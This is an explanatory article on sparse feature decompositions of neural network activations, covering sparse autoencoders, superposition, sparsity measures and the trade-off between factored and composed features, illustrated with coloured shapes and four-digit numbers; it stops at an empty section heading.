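# Sparse feature decompositions: from shared concepts to one feature per input, and sparsity as a target for interpretability

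## What it means to split a representation into features

A sparse feature decomposition describes the internal activity of a neural network as a sum of a few parts, called features, drawn for each input from a much longer list. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. The same activity can be split into a few broad concepts that recur across many inputs, into a separate feature for every input the network might receive, or into something in between. These decompositions differ in sparsity, which is greater when fewer features are active at once. Interpretability researchers have mostly assumed that sparser decompositions are easier to understand, and often that they are closer to what the network does, but how far this holds is still in dispute.

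A network processes its input in a series of layers, and for each input, each layer produces a list of numbers called its activation vector. A language model receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and every token has its own activation vector at every layer. In many layers, each number is the output of one neuron, a unit that adds up its inputs and applies a simple non-linear function. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) decomposes the activations of a language model with one such layer, which has 512 neurons and so produces 512 numbers for each token.

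### Why neurons make poor units

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, so explaining a network one neuron at a time only sometimes works. Bricken and colleagues cite a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. In their own small language model, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, add a causal condition to the definition. For a neuron to count as polysemantic, changing its output must also shift the model's behaviour on each of the unrelated concepts.

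The usual explanation is superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions. Each feature gets its own direction in the space of activation vectors, and the directions overlap a little. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced the effect in a tiny network that had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were active all the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each was active only rarely, the network began to store the others as well. The overlap between directions causes interference. Five directions spread evenly over a plane lie 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also produces a false signal of 0.31 along each neighbour's direction. If features are rare, two neighbours are seldom active together, and a non-linear function can remove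 the small false signals. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large models, and Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, leave open whether it is true of them or only a useful way to think about them.

Neurons can also have mixed meanings without superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with a single neuron that can only be on or off, and four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires in one context, the model predicts perfectly there and splits its probability evenly among three tokens elsewhere, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires in two contexts, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the mixed neuron. The same group also trained models in which only one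 neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition. They still found neurons with mixed meanings, so a network can be hard to interpret even when its activity is as sparse as possible.

### The decomposition formula

If neurons are the wrong units, other directions may be better ones. The standard form of the idea is

a(x) ≈ Σᵢ cᵢ(x) fᵢ

Here x is an input, such as a token together with the text before it, and a(x) is the activation vector for that input, a list of d numbers. Each fᵢ is a feature direction, also a list of d numbers, usually scaled to length 1. The coefficient cᵢ(x) is a number that measures how strongly feature i is present on input x, and in the common methods it is never negative. The index i runs from 1 to m, and the m directions together form the dictionary. The directions stay fixed while the coefficients change from input to input. Most versions add a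 vector b that is the same for all inputs. The sign ≈ allows for an error, which is the part of a(x) that the sum leaves out.

Features are added linearly, but a feature's coefficient can depend on the input in a highly non-linear way, as *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) stresses. For example, whether text is in Arabic is a complicated function of the raw characters, even if the network stores the answer along a straight line. There is some evidence that adding directions is a fair description of how networks represent concepts. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) added an image network's activation vectors for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball. The sum was close to the vector for a picture that showed both. The pattern held over ten further examples, while adding the pixels of the pictures gave no such match. However, Sharkey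 and colleagues cite work that found models that store some concepts in other ways.

When m is larger than d, the formula allows many ways to write the same vector. Take d = 2 and three directions, f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (0, 1) and f₃ = (0.71, 0.71). The vector (1, 1) equals f₁ + f₂ and also, up to rounding, 1.41 f₃. We can't tell from the vector alone which description the network uses, so we need another rule to choose between them. Most researchers choose the description with fewer active features.

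### Measuring sparsity

L0 is the number of features with a non-zero coefficient on an input, and researchers usually quote its average over many inputs. A feature's density is the share of inputs on which it is active. An invented dictionary of five features, applied to five tokens, shows the difference. The entries are coefficients.

| Token | English text | Capital letter | Plural noun | Digit | Arabic script | L0 | L1 |
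|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dogs" | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4.5 |
| "the" | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.0 |
| "houses" | 1.0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2.5 |
| "42" | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 | 2 | 3.5 |
| an Arabic letter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 1 | 5.0 |
| **Density** | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | | |

L0 is the number of non-zero entries in a row, and a feature's density is the fraction of entries in its column that are non-zero. Average L0 is 9/5 = 1.8, and the five densities also add up to 1.8, because both are the nine non-zero entries divided by the five tokens. A feature can be active on most tokens even when average L0 is low, as "English text" is here on four tokens out of five. If the dictionary gained five more features that never fired, average L0 would stay at 1.8 while the average density fell from 0.36 to 0.18. Densities in real dictionaries can be tiny. Arabic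 script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens in the model that Bricken and colleagues studied, so a feature that fired on exactly those tokens would have a density of 0.0013.

The last column of the table, L1, is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. Training uses it in place of L0 because the usual training method works by following slopes downhill. L0 jumps from 0 to 1 when a coefficient becomes nonzero and is flat after that, so it has no slope to follow. L1 has a slope everywhere except at zero, and minimising it tends to give the same solutions as minimising L0. In the two-dimensional example above, 1.41 f₃ has a lower L1 than f₁ + f₂ (1.41 compared with 2), as well as a lower L0. But the two measures can rank inputs differently. The Arabic letter in the table has the joint lowest L0 and the highest L1, because its one coefficient is large.

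### How a sparse autoencoder works

Finding the coefficients means recovering m numbers from d, with m much larger than d. This is possible only because the coefficients are sparse, and even then the exact problem is intractable in general. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates the solution using little compute. It is a small network that researchers train on the activation vectors of a larger network, which stays fixed.

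The encoder comes first. It subtracts the constant b from the activation vector, multiplies the result by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned offset for each feature, and sets every negative number to zero (an operation known as ReLU). What comes out is the sparse code, the list of coefficients c₁(x) to cₘ(x), most of them zero. In the main run of Bricken and colleagues this list had 4,096 entries for 512 neurons, and in their largest it had 131,072. The decoder then applies the formula: it multiplies each direction fᵢ by its coefficient, adds up the results and puts b back, which gives a reconstruction â(x). Training adjusts the weights, offsets and directions so as to lower the loss

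‖a(x) − â(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ |cᵢ(x)|

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the true vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the L1 penalty, weighted by a number λ that the researcher chooses. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that a higher λ gives fewer active features but a worse reconstruction.

A feature at right angles to all the others, with true strength s, contributes (s − c)² + λc to the loss. This is lowest at c = s − λ/2, or at zero if s is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a feature of strength 3 comes out as 2.8, and one of strength 0.15 disappears. The penalty therefore switches off weak features, as intended, but also understates strong ones. A common alternative, explained in *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026), drops the penalty and caps L0 directly by keeping only the K largest coefficients on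 each input.

Bricken and colleagues chose SAEs over stronger algorithms partly because a stronger algorithm might recover features that the network itself cannot read from its activations. An SAE's encoder is about as powerful as one of the network's own layers. In large models, an SAE's output still only roughly approximates the original activations. Sharkey and colleagues report a 2024 test in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the output of an SAE with 16 million features. The model's predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

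Transcoders and crosscoders are variants of the SAE that are trained to match different outputs. A transcoder takes in the activations at one point in the network and learns to produce those of a later layer, so it approximates a step of the network's computation, while an SAE only reconstructs its own input. A crosscoder uses a single set of features to reconstruct the activations of several layers at once.

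### Local, dense and sparse codes

The idea is much older than language models. Neuroscientists had long asked how many cells the brain uses to represent one thing. A local code, at one extreme, has a separate unit for each item. Földiák (2002), in *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*, compares it to a keyboard, where each letter has its own key. Such a unit is popularly called a "grandmother cell", a neuron that responds only to the sight of one's grandmother. Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "grandmother cell"*, traces the term to a parable that Jerry Lettvin told in 1967. A dense code, at the other extreme, uses about half of the units for any item, as in the binary codes that computers use for letters.

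The two extremes, local and dense codes, both have drawbacks. With 100 on-or-off units, a local code can represent 100 items and a dense one up to 2¹⁰⁰. A local code is easy to read and quick to learn from. Because its items share no units, new associations never disturb old ones, but nothing learned about one item carries over to another. A dense code can generalise, but its patterns interfere, and a reader has to look at all the units at once to decode them. Sparse codes, in which a small share of units are active, fall between the two. Three active units out of 100 already allow 161,700 patterns, and what the network learns about one pattern can carry over to others that share a unit with it.

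Barlow (1972), in *Single Units and Sensation*, argued that the sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as it can with as few active neurons as possible, and that each high-level neuron stands for something about as complex as what a word names. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, turned the preference for few active units into an algorithm. They wrote small patches of nature photographs as weighted sums of learned patterns, and minimised reconstruction error plus a sparseness cost. One of the costs they tried was the absolute value, which gives their objective the same form as the SAE loss, although they solved for the best coefficients afresh for each image, while an SAE computes them in one pass. The learned patterns were small, oriented edges, much like those that cells in the primary visual cortex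 respond to. This result did a lot to persuade people that sparsity finds real structure, but it concerns images and brains, and does not show that sparsity also finds the working parts of an artificial network.

The neuroscientists also distinguished L0 from density, calling them population sparseness and lifetime sparseness, and they were wary of treating either as the aim. Földiák and Endres (2008) write in *Sparse coding* that sparseness is "not an ultimate goal of encoding". Földiák's reason is that a code that assigns each item a random handful of units can be exactly as sparse as one whose units stand for meaningful properties, so no count of active units can distinguish the two. An observer could use the random code only to tell which item was present. In the meaningful code, the overlap between two patterns also shows in what respect the items are alike, and a new item can be understood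 from its properties.

### Three meanings of "feature"

The harder question is therefore what the units stand for, and the word "feature" tends to make it less clear. Elhage and colleagues considered several definitions but did not firmly settle on one. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions, dictionary elements and parts of circuuits among the things researchers use the word for, and some authors now call an SAE's dictionary elements "latents" to avoid confusion. "Feature" can mean a property of the data, a direction in activation space, or a variable that the network computes with, and these three meanings need to be kept separate here.

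An Arabic-script feature that Bricken and colleagues examined closely has all three. The property is that a piece of text is in Arabic script, which is true whether or not a network reads the text. Peng and colleagues call this property a concept and reserve "feature" for the number inside the network. The direction is a list of 512 numbers, 27 of them at least 0.1 in size, so no single neuron represents the property. The property and direction match only loosely. Of the tokens on which the feature is active, 81% are in Arabic script, rising to 98% where it is strongly active. The feature is also inactive on some Arabic text, such as the prefix "al-", which activates a different feature in the same dictionary.

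Training an SAE does not show whether the network computes with that direction. The loss depends only on activation vectors, so, as Bricken and colleagues point out, a learned feature could in theory reflect a pattern in the text that the network does not use. They tested this by setting the feature to zero, which made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. Barez and colleagues include this kind of test in their definition, which requires a feature to be causally relevant to its concept as well as predictive of it. Passing the test does not fully show how the network stores the concept. Their example is a direction that makes a language model more or less likely to refuse a request. It clearly affects refusal, but other structures in the model that have not yet been identified may also affect it.

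## The range from shared concepts to one feature per input, and how sparsity changes along it

A decomposition can treat a red square as one feature or as two. In 1989, the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe used coloured shapes to compare several ways a group of neurons could represent the same objects. In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) worked out what a later layer of an artificial network could compute from each of Thorpe's examples.

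### Coloured shapes

Five colours (white, red, green, blue and black) and three shapes (circle, triangle and square) make 15 combinations. Neurons that can only be on or off can represent these in several ways. Thorpe's "local" code has a neuron for every combination, so it needs 15 neurons and turns on one at a time. His "semi-local" code has a neuron for every colour and every shape, so it needs 8 and turns on two at a time. His "highly distributed" code gives each combination an arbitrary binary number, which takes only four neurons because four neurons have 16 possible patterns. The "semi-distributed" code represents colour and shape separately but spreads each over several neurons. In Olah's example, neurons A and B together stand for green, and D and E together stand for square.

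A neuron in the next layer adds up its weighted inputs and fires if the total passes a threshold. From the local code it can pick out any set of coloured shapes, because each combination of colour and shape has its own weight. For example, it could fire for black circles and white triangles, but not for black triangles or white circles. No neuron can do this from the semi-local code, where the total for an object is a colour weight plus a shape weight. The totals for a black circle and a white triangle have the same sum as the totals for a black triangle and a white circle, so the first two can't both be above the threshold while the other two are below it.

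The local code can also represent several objects at once. A red circle and a blue square turn on two neurons, and no other pair of objects turns on the same two. In the semi-local code, the same objects turn on "red", "blue", "circle" and "square", as would a blue circle and a red square. The four-neuron code is the most limited. Its 16 patterns form 65,536 possible sets, and a single neuron with a threshold can pick out only 1,882 of them. Olah notes that a linear function cannot select most colours and shapes from such a code.

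The semi-local code works best when a combination is new. Suppose a later neuron learns to detect red things from red circles and red squares, and red triangles never occur in training. With the semi-local code, it can use the "red" neuron, which will also be on for a red triangle. With the local code, the neuron for red triangles was never on during training, so the later neuron has not learned how to respond to it. With the four-neuron code, the red triangle has an arbitrary pattern, so the later neuron's response will be arbitrary too.

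Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, proved that under certain conditions a network can generalise to unseen combinations of attributes only if its representation is a sum of separate parts. In their setting, each attribute has two values, and linear classifiers learn from some of the combinations. The classifiers must get all the other combinations right, and must give the same probabilities whichever permitted set of combinations they learned from. If they do, every activation vector is a sum of one vector per attribute, and changing one attribute moves the activation vector at right angles to changing another. Uselis and colleagues call the strong demand for identical probabilities an idealisation. In three families of image networks (CLIP, SigLIP and DINO), sums of this kind explained 40%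 to 60% of the variation in the relevant part of the activations, compared with 12% to 42% in a random baseline. The networks that fitted the pattern better also did better on unseen combinations. Trained image networks therefore seem to be partly factored, and the factoring seems to be useful, although a correlation across models can't show that it causes the better results.

Researchers often train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a network's activations, but a probe's success doesn't show which code the network uses. A probe for "red" would succeed on the local code by adding up the neurons for red circles, red triangles and red squares. Olah points out that it would be odd to say that this code has a "red" feature.

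Olah argues that Thorpe's codes, which appear to lie on one scale from local to distributed, differ in two ways. The semi-local code saves neurons by composition, building many objects out of a few reusable parts. The four-neuron code saves them by superposition and, like the local code, represents whole combinations. These strategies compete for the 2ᵐ patterns that m on-or-off neurons can form. If n features can occur in any combination, they need 2ⁿ patterns, so n can't exceed m. If only one feature can occur at a time, the neurons can represent 2ᵐ features, although reading them out takes a non-linear step. When only a few of many features are active at once, some combinations hardly ever occur, and the network can use their patterns for superposition.

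*Decomposing Activations into Features* (Hänni, Mendel and Kozaronek, 2023) divides the methods for finding features similarly. Sparse methods make most sense if a layer has at least as many features as dimensions. Older methods such as principal component analysis, which looks for the few directions that explain most of the variation, make most sense if it has no more features than dimensions. The choice between factored and composed features affects which condition a layer meets, because there are many more combinations than parts. This choice is separate from superposition, because a feature for "red square" is the same feature whether it has its own neuron or a direction that overlaps with others.

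### Factored, composed and one-per-input features

A factored feature represents a single attribute, such as "red" or "square", and a composed feature represents a combination, such as "red square". *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, draws the same contrast between a "product representation" and a "composed representation". With two colours and two shapes, each object activates two features in the product representation but only one in the composed representation.

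With more attributes, there are intermediate decompositions. Suppose that r attributes fully describe an input, and each takes exactly one of n possible values. We can sort the attributes into groups and give each group one feature for every combination of its values. If each attribute has its own group, there are rn features and r of them are active. If all the attributes are in one group, there are nʳ features and one is active, which is the one-per-input decomposition. Each group always has exactly one active feature, so L0 is the number of groups, and merging groups always lowers it.

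The one-per-input decomposition is a local code for whole inputs. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) called local codes the most straightforward scheme, so natural that many people had assumed they were the best way to use a network.

An SAE with enough features could also end up with one feature per input. Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, argued that a penalty on active features rewards an SAE for learning common combinations, since it can then turn on one feature instead of two. A commenter on the post added that with unlimited features and data, an SAE could reconstruct every activation vector perfectly from a single active feature, and would have "discarded all of the structure present in your data". Someone replying doubted that a simple SAE could quite do this, because a feature that fires for one direction also tends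 to fire for nearby directions. Still, if we wanted only sparsity and accurate reconstruction, a list of all the inputs would be an ideal decomposition.

### The numbers 0000 to 9999

Four-digit numbers illustrate the cases in between. Suppose each input is a number from 0000 to 9999, all equally common. With a feature for every digit in every position, 7341 turns on "thousands digit 7", "hundreds digit 3", "tens digit 4" and "units digit 1". With two-digit blocks, it turns on "starts with 73" and "ends with 41". With one feature per number, it turns on "7341". The table also includes an uneven grouping, which joins only the first three digits, and a dictionary with a single magnitude feature, whose coefficient is the number itself. The last two columns give the number of features a neuron in the next layer has to read.

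| Dictionary | Features | L0 | Density of each feature | Read by "is even" | Read by a fact about 7341 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single digits | 40 | 4 | 0.1 | 5 | 4 |
| Two-digit blocks | 200 | 2 | 0.01 | 50 | 2 |
| First three digits, last digit | 1,010 | 2 | 0.001 or 0.1 | 5 | 2 |
| One per number | 10,000 | 1 | 0.0001 | 5,000 | 1 |
| Magnitude | 1 | 1 | 0.9999 | not possible in one step | not possible in one step |

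Going from features for single digits to one feature per number reduces L0 by a factor of 4, but makes the dictionary 250 times larger and each feature a thousand times rarer. L0 therefore doesn't reflect most of what changes along the range. Of the two dictionaries with an L0 of 2, one has five times as many features as the other and needs a tenth as many connections to test whether a number is even.

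The magnitude feature shows the problem with L0 most clearly. Its coefficient is zero only for 0000, so its exact L0 is 0.9999, which is as sparse as giving each number its own feature. But the magnitude feature is active on all the numbers except one, while each of those 10,000 features is active on only one. When every number has its own feature, the active coefficient is always 1, and all the information is in which feature is on. With the magnitude feature, all the information is in the size of the coefficient, which a reader has to know to within one part in 10,000. L0 counts both coefficients the same way, so to tell the two cases apart we need at least the density, or some measure of how much information a coefficient carries.

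A magnitude feature is still useful for some tests. To test whether a number is at least 5,000, a later neuron needs only this one feature and a threshold. It would need 5 single-digit features, 50 two-digit blocks or 5,000 number features to do the same. A feature that alternated between high and low on successive numbers would make it just as easy to test whether a number is even. Networks that do arithmetic can have periodic features of this kind, known as Fourier features.

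### What a later layer has to read

The last two columns of the table move in opposite directions. Evenness depends only on the units digit, so a neuron that tests for it can read the features for 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 in that position. If the dictionary has no single-digit features, the neuron has to read the features for all 50 even two-digit endings or all 5,000 even numbers. A fact about one number, for example that 7341 opens a certain lock, is easiest to read from a feature for that number. To read it from single-digit features, a neuron needs four equal weights and a threshold that only all four together can pass. The 36 other numbers that share three digits with 7341 in the same positions each come within one weight of that threshold.

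Which dictionary needs the fewest connections therefore depends on what the network computes. With one test for evenness and 1,000 facts about single numbers, single digits need 4,005 connections and one feature per number needs 6,000. With 2,000 facts, single digits need 8,005 and one feature per number needs only 7,000. The two-digit blocks need fewer than either, with 2,050 connections for 1,000 facts and 4,050 for 2,000, and the uneven grouping needs fewer still, with 2,005 and 4,005. This advantage over the blocks depends on evenness being the only general test. If the network instead tested whether numbers were at least 5,000, the uneven grouping would need 500 connections for the test, and the blocks only 50. A good grouping joins the attributes that later computations use together and separates the ones they use separately, and we can't identify it by counting active features. A network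 may also need to read both general properties and single facts from the same layer, and it has been argued that some networks use two decompositions at once for this reason.

These counts leave out the connections needed to produce the features. A layer that takes single digits as input and produces a feature for every number needs four connections per feature, or 40,000 in all. That many connections are hard to justify unless the network uses the features heavily.

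A single neuron cannot compute some properties from a factored dictionary. Whether a number is a multiple of 4 depends on its last two digits, so a neuron can detect this from two-digit blocks by reading the features for the 25 qualifying endings, from 00 to 96. It cannot do so from single-digit features, for the same reason as in the case of the black circle and the white triangle. The neuron should fire for the endings 00 and 12 but not for 10 and 02, yet both pairs use the same four digit features. Whether a number is a multiple of 3 depends on all four digits, so even the blocks are not enough. With one feature per number, a neuron can read the features for all 3,334 multiples of 3. A deeper network could compute either property from the digits in several steps, so a composed feature can reduce the number of layers needed as well as the number of connections.

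The restriction on factored features also makes them generalise. Suppose a later layer has to learn an output that is a sum of contributions from the active features, such as the value of 7341 as 7,000 + 300 + 40 + 1. With single-digit features, it can learn this from 37 examples, which are 0000 and the 36 numbers that differ from it in one digit. All the other outputs follow by addition. With two-digit blocks it needs 199 examples, and with one feature per number it needs all 10,000. In general, r single attributes with n values each require 1 + r(n − 1) examples. Uselis and colleagues also give this number as enough to generalise to all nʳ combinations, when the examples are well chosen. A layer that reads one feature per input can learn any function, but only because it treats every input as a separate case.

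A language model receives its text in the one-per-input form. Each token has its own entry in the vocabulary, and no entry refers to another. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, would discover parts that such a vocabulary hides. They ran five random processes side by side. At each step, three of the processes each produced one of three symbols, and the other two each produced one of four. The researchers gave each of the 432 possible combinations its own token and added one token to mark the start of a sequence. The model saw only these tokens, with nothing to show which symbols each combination contained.

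To predict the next token, the model must track the hidden states of the processes. Each has a three-dimensional state, so tracking them jointly takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking them separately takes 5 × 2 = 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the model's activations, whereas a joint representation would have needed 135. The model's first representation of its tokens was already factored, using about 12 dimensions for the 432 combinations. Five separate sets of symbols need 12 dimensions, two for each set of three symbols and three for each set of four.

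The models factored at first even when factoring was not the best solution. Shai and colleagues also replaced some tokens at random, which links the model's uncertainty about one process to its uncertainty about the others, so tracking each process separately loses information. The models still settled on about 10 dimensions early in training, though when there was a lot of noise they later expanded into more dimensions and predicted better. Transformers therefore seem to have some preference for factored representations, at least when the data really consist of parts. But these were small models trained on artificial data, and their parts were not sparse features. The network gave each process its own plane, and the activations varied all over it, although an SAE could cut that plane into many sparse pieces.

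### When composed features are less sparse

In the examples so far, every attribute has one value at a time, which is why composed features always have a lower L0. This can change when several values are active together. With k active values in each of two attributes, a factored dictionary has 2k active features, while a composed one has k² if every active value of one attribute combines with every active value of the other. When k is 1, the composed dictionary is sparser, with 1 active feature against 2. When k is 2, both have 4. The factored dictionary is sparser from k = 3 onwards, starting with 6 active features against 9.

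A passage might concern law, finance and history at once, while the current token is a noun, plural and capitalised. The three topics and three grammatical properties form nine combinations, such as "plural word in a legal text", and all nine are present. Lucius Bushnaq, who co-wrote *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, gave a similar example in reply to a comment. It has two attributes with nine possible values each, and on average three values of each are active. A composed dictionary, with one feature per combination, has 81 features and an L0 of 9. A factored dictionary, with one feature per value, has 18 features and an L0 of 6. He concluded that a well-tuned SAE would learn the 18, but that the network might still compute with the 81, perhaps because they are more convenient for later layers. In his view, an SAE trained on only one layer's activations can't show which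 set the network uses, because the network need not use the one with the lowest L0.

Bushnaq's numbers apply only if all the combinations are present. A picture of a red square, a blue circle and a green triangle also has three active colours and three active shapes, but it contains only three of the nine combinations. Composed features then have an L0 of 3, compared with 6 for factored features, and they also record which colour belongs to which shape.

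Even in the example with topics and grammar, fewer than nine composed features can rebuild the activation vector. Suppose that the vector is the sum of three topic directions and three grammatical directions, all at strength 1, and that each composed direction is the sum of its two parts. Any three composed features that each cover a different topic and a different grammatical property then add up to the vector. But "plural word in a legal text" would sometimes be off for a plural word in a legal text, because "plural" and "legal text" had each been paired with something else. An SAE's encoder scores each feature separately in a single pass, so it has no obvious way to choose a pairing, and if its features fire whenever both their parts are present, all nine will be active.

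Using L1 in place of L0 makes composed features look better. If "red" and "square" are directions of length 1 at right angles, a red square with both at strength 1 is the vector (1, 1) from the earlier two-dimensional example. Its L1 is 2 with factored features and √2 (about 1.41) with one composed feature of length 1. A comment on *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) used this calculation to explain why the paper's SAEs learned combinations. For a four-digit number, under the same assumptions, L1 is 4 with single digits, 2.83 with two-digit blocks and 2 with one feature per number.

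Unlike L0, L1 still favors composed features when more values are active. With three topics and three grammatical properties active at equal strength, the factored L1 is 6. The composed L1 is 3√2, or about 4.24, whether the SAE uses three composed features or spreads the same total over all nine. Bushnaq's conclusion about what a well-tuned SAE would learn may therefore depend on whether its training limits L0 or L1.

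Dictionary size also matters. Two attributes with n values each have n² combinations but only 2n separate values, so as n grows, the combinations soon outnumber the available features and each becomes rare. Anders and colleagues used two values per attribute, which makes both counts 4. They expect SAEs to switch to representing the separate values as n grows, except perhaps for pairs that nearly always occur together.

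### Concepts as sets of data points

We can compare all of these dictionaries by which inputs each feature responds to. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) propose defining a concept as a set of data points and describing an SAE feature by the set of inputs that activate it. A more specific concept is then a subset of a more general one, and a conjunction such as "red and square" is the intersection of two sets. When a broad feature splits into narrower ones, its set splits into smaller sets that hardly overlap.

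In the number example, "units digit 1" is a set of 1,000 numbers. "Ends with 41" is the intersection of two such sets and has 100 members. "7341" is the intersection of four and has one member. Going from factored to one-per-input features means replacing large overlapping sets with their intersections until no sets overlap.

Zhang and colleagues use two maps from formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that studies how objects share attributes. For a set A of inputs, f(A) is the list of features that are active on every member of A. For a list M of features, g(M) is the set of inputs on which all of them are active. The combined map g(f(A)) gives the smallest set containing A that can be defined by requiring certain features in the dictionary to be active together. In the single-digit dictionary, the numbers 7341 and 7342 share three features (7, 3 and 4 in the first three positions),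 so g(f(A)) is the ten numbers from 7340 to 7349. With two-digit blocks, they share only "starts with 73", and the set grows to 100 numbers. With one feature per number, they share nothing, so the set is all 10,000 numbers, and by this measure 7341 is no closer to 7342 than to 0000.

The same maps show how many sets of numbers each dictionary can single out. The factored dictionary has 40 features and can single out 11⁴ = 14,641 different sets by requiring some digits and leaving others open. These sets range from all the numbers down to each number by itself. The one-per-number dictionary has 10,000 features but can single out only 10,001 sets, which are each number and the full range. Neither dictionary can single out the even numbers in this way, because they are a union of several sets, so a later layer has to add features together to get them.

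Real SAE features can't be active on just any set of inputs. In an SAE that uses ReLU, each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so a single feature can't pick out a cluster surrounded by other clusters. Several features together can, if each excludes a different part of the surroundings. Zhang and colleagues tested this with an artificial cluster. They scored how well the SAE's active region matched the cluster from 0 to 1, penalising both missed points and wrongly included ones. The best single feature scored 0.405, and seven features together scored 0.887. Here the concept corresponds to a group of features, and examining them one at a time would give the impression that the SAE had missed it.

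This definition ignores how strongly a feature is active. The set for the magnitude feature is every number except 0000. A feature with the same strength on all of those numbers would have the same set, even though it would give almost no information about which number was present. Sets therefore suit features that are either on or off much better than features whose strength varies.

SAE features also match human concepts less closely than the number example might suggest. Zhang and colleagues examined 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, using concepts such as "starts with b". For each letter, they took the most specific feature that was active on at least 70% of the tokens starting with it. Only 5% of these features closely matched their letter. Most were broader, and the one for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", as if it detected a "b" near the start of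 a word or of one of its parts. No single feature matched words that both begin with a capital and follow a space, and the nearest equivalent was the overlap of two features. A real dictionary can therefore be more factored for one concept and more composed for another, and many of its features are active on sets of inputs that have no simple human name.

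## The argument for starting from a sparse decomposition

Researchers who want to understand a network often train a sparse dictionary first, even though many of its features match no simple human concept. Their reasons appear in many different papers and discussions, and together they form an argument with four premises:

1. We can understand a network only through parts that make sense one at a time.
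2. Most of what a network represents is rare in its data, so the right parts are rarely active.
3. Among equally accurate decompositions, sparsity singles one out.
4. Starting with features that are too fine costs little, because we can later group the ones that the network treats alike.

Each premise has met a serious objection. The first three still hold in a weaker form, but the objection to the fourth is harder to answer because it casts doubt on whether one layer's activations contain enough information to find the network's features.

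### Parts that make sense one at a time

Without parts, we would have to study a network input by input, which soon becomes impossible. Jason Gross, a researcher in interpretability and software verification, gives an example in his interview with Filan, *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*. A small transformer that picks the largest of four numbers can be run on every possible input in about a minute and a half. For the largest of 20 numbers, this would take roughly as long as training GPT-4. Parts avoid this problem if each has a fixed meaning. In the four-digit example, 40 explanations, one for each digit in each position, cover all 10,000 inputs. If the effect of "tens digit 4" depended on the other three digits, we would again have to study 10,000 cases.

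Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, requires any mechanistic explanation to identify particular components or features and fit them together into a larger account. The explanation must also predict what happens on new examples and when researchers edit those parts.

Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that networks represent many things as directions, but he thinks what he calls the strong feature hypothesis is probably false. Under this hypothesis, the whole computation consists of such directions, each representing something a person can understand in isolation, so a long enough list of features would completely describe the network.

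One reason is that a variable can have a clear job but no meaning outside the program. A program that repeats a step may keep a counter, which corresponds to nothing in the input or the output. Someone who looked only at which inputs made the counter high would struggle to explain it. Some knowledge may not be stored in a variable at all. The chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because it did better in a long search through possible continuations, and no single variable has to represent that reason. Smith also doubts that there is a natural list of simple concepts. It is unclear, for example, whether "greyhound" is part of "dog" or a concept of its own. A label can also leave out most of the explanation. If a network has an Arabic feature, we still don't know whether it responds only to letters of the alphabet or also to grammar.

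Smith compares the search for ever more features to Borges's story "Funes the Memorious". Funes, who has a perfect memory, gives every number its own name and can't understand why this is the opposite of a number system. The dictionary with one feature per number has the same fault.

Evidence also suggests that a feature's meaning can change from one text to another. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied pairs of SAE features with nearly opposite directions in Gemma-2-2B. In one text, one feature of a pair was active on facts about casinos and the other on the search for a buyer. In another text, the same two features were active on healthcare and a press conference. The researchers then pushed the model's activations along each direction while it continued a text, and had another language model judge which feature's examples the continuation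 resembled. For the 11 pairs that responded best, the judge was undecided in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. Sun and colleagues can't rule out that these features have some general meaning that is hard to put into words, but a single label based on examples from many texts would have missed what the features did in each one.

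Smith, who works on SAEs, thinks they can be useful even if the strong hypothesis is false. We can find examples of something worrying inside a network if many important things have readable directions, but we need the strong hypothesis to show that a network is safe by checking a complete list of its features. The premise is therefore reasonable as a claim that some parts make sense one at a time, but the word "only" is hard to defend.

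### Rare concepts and dense features

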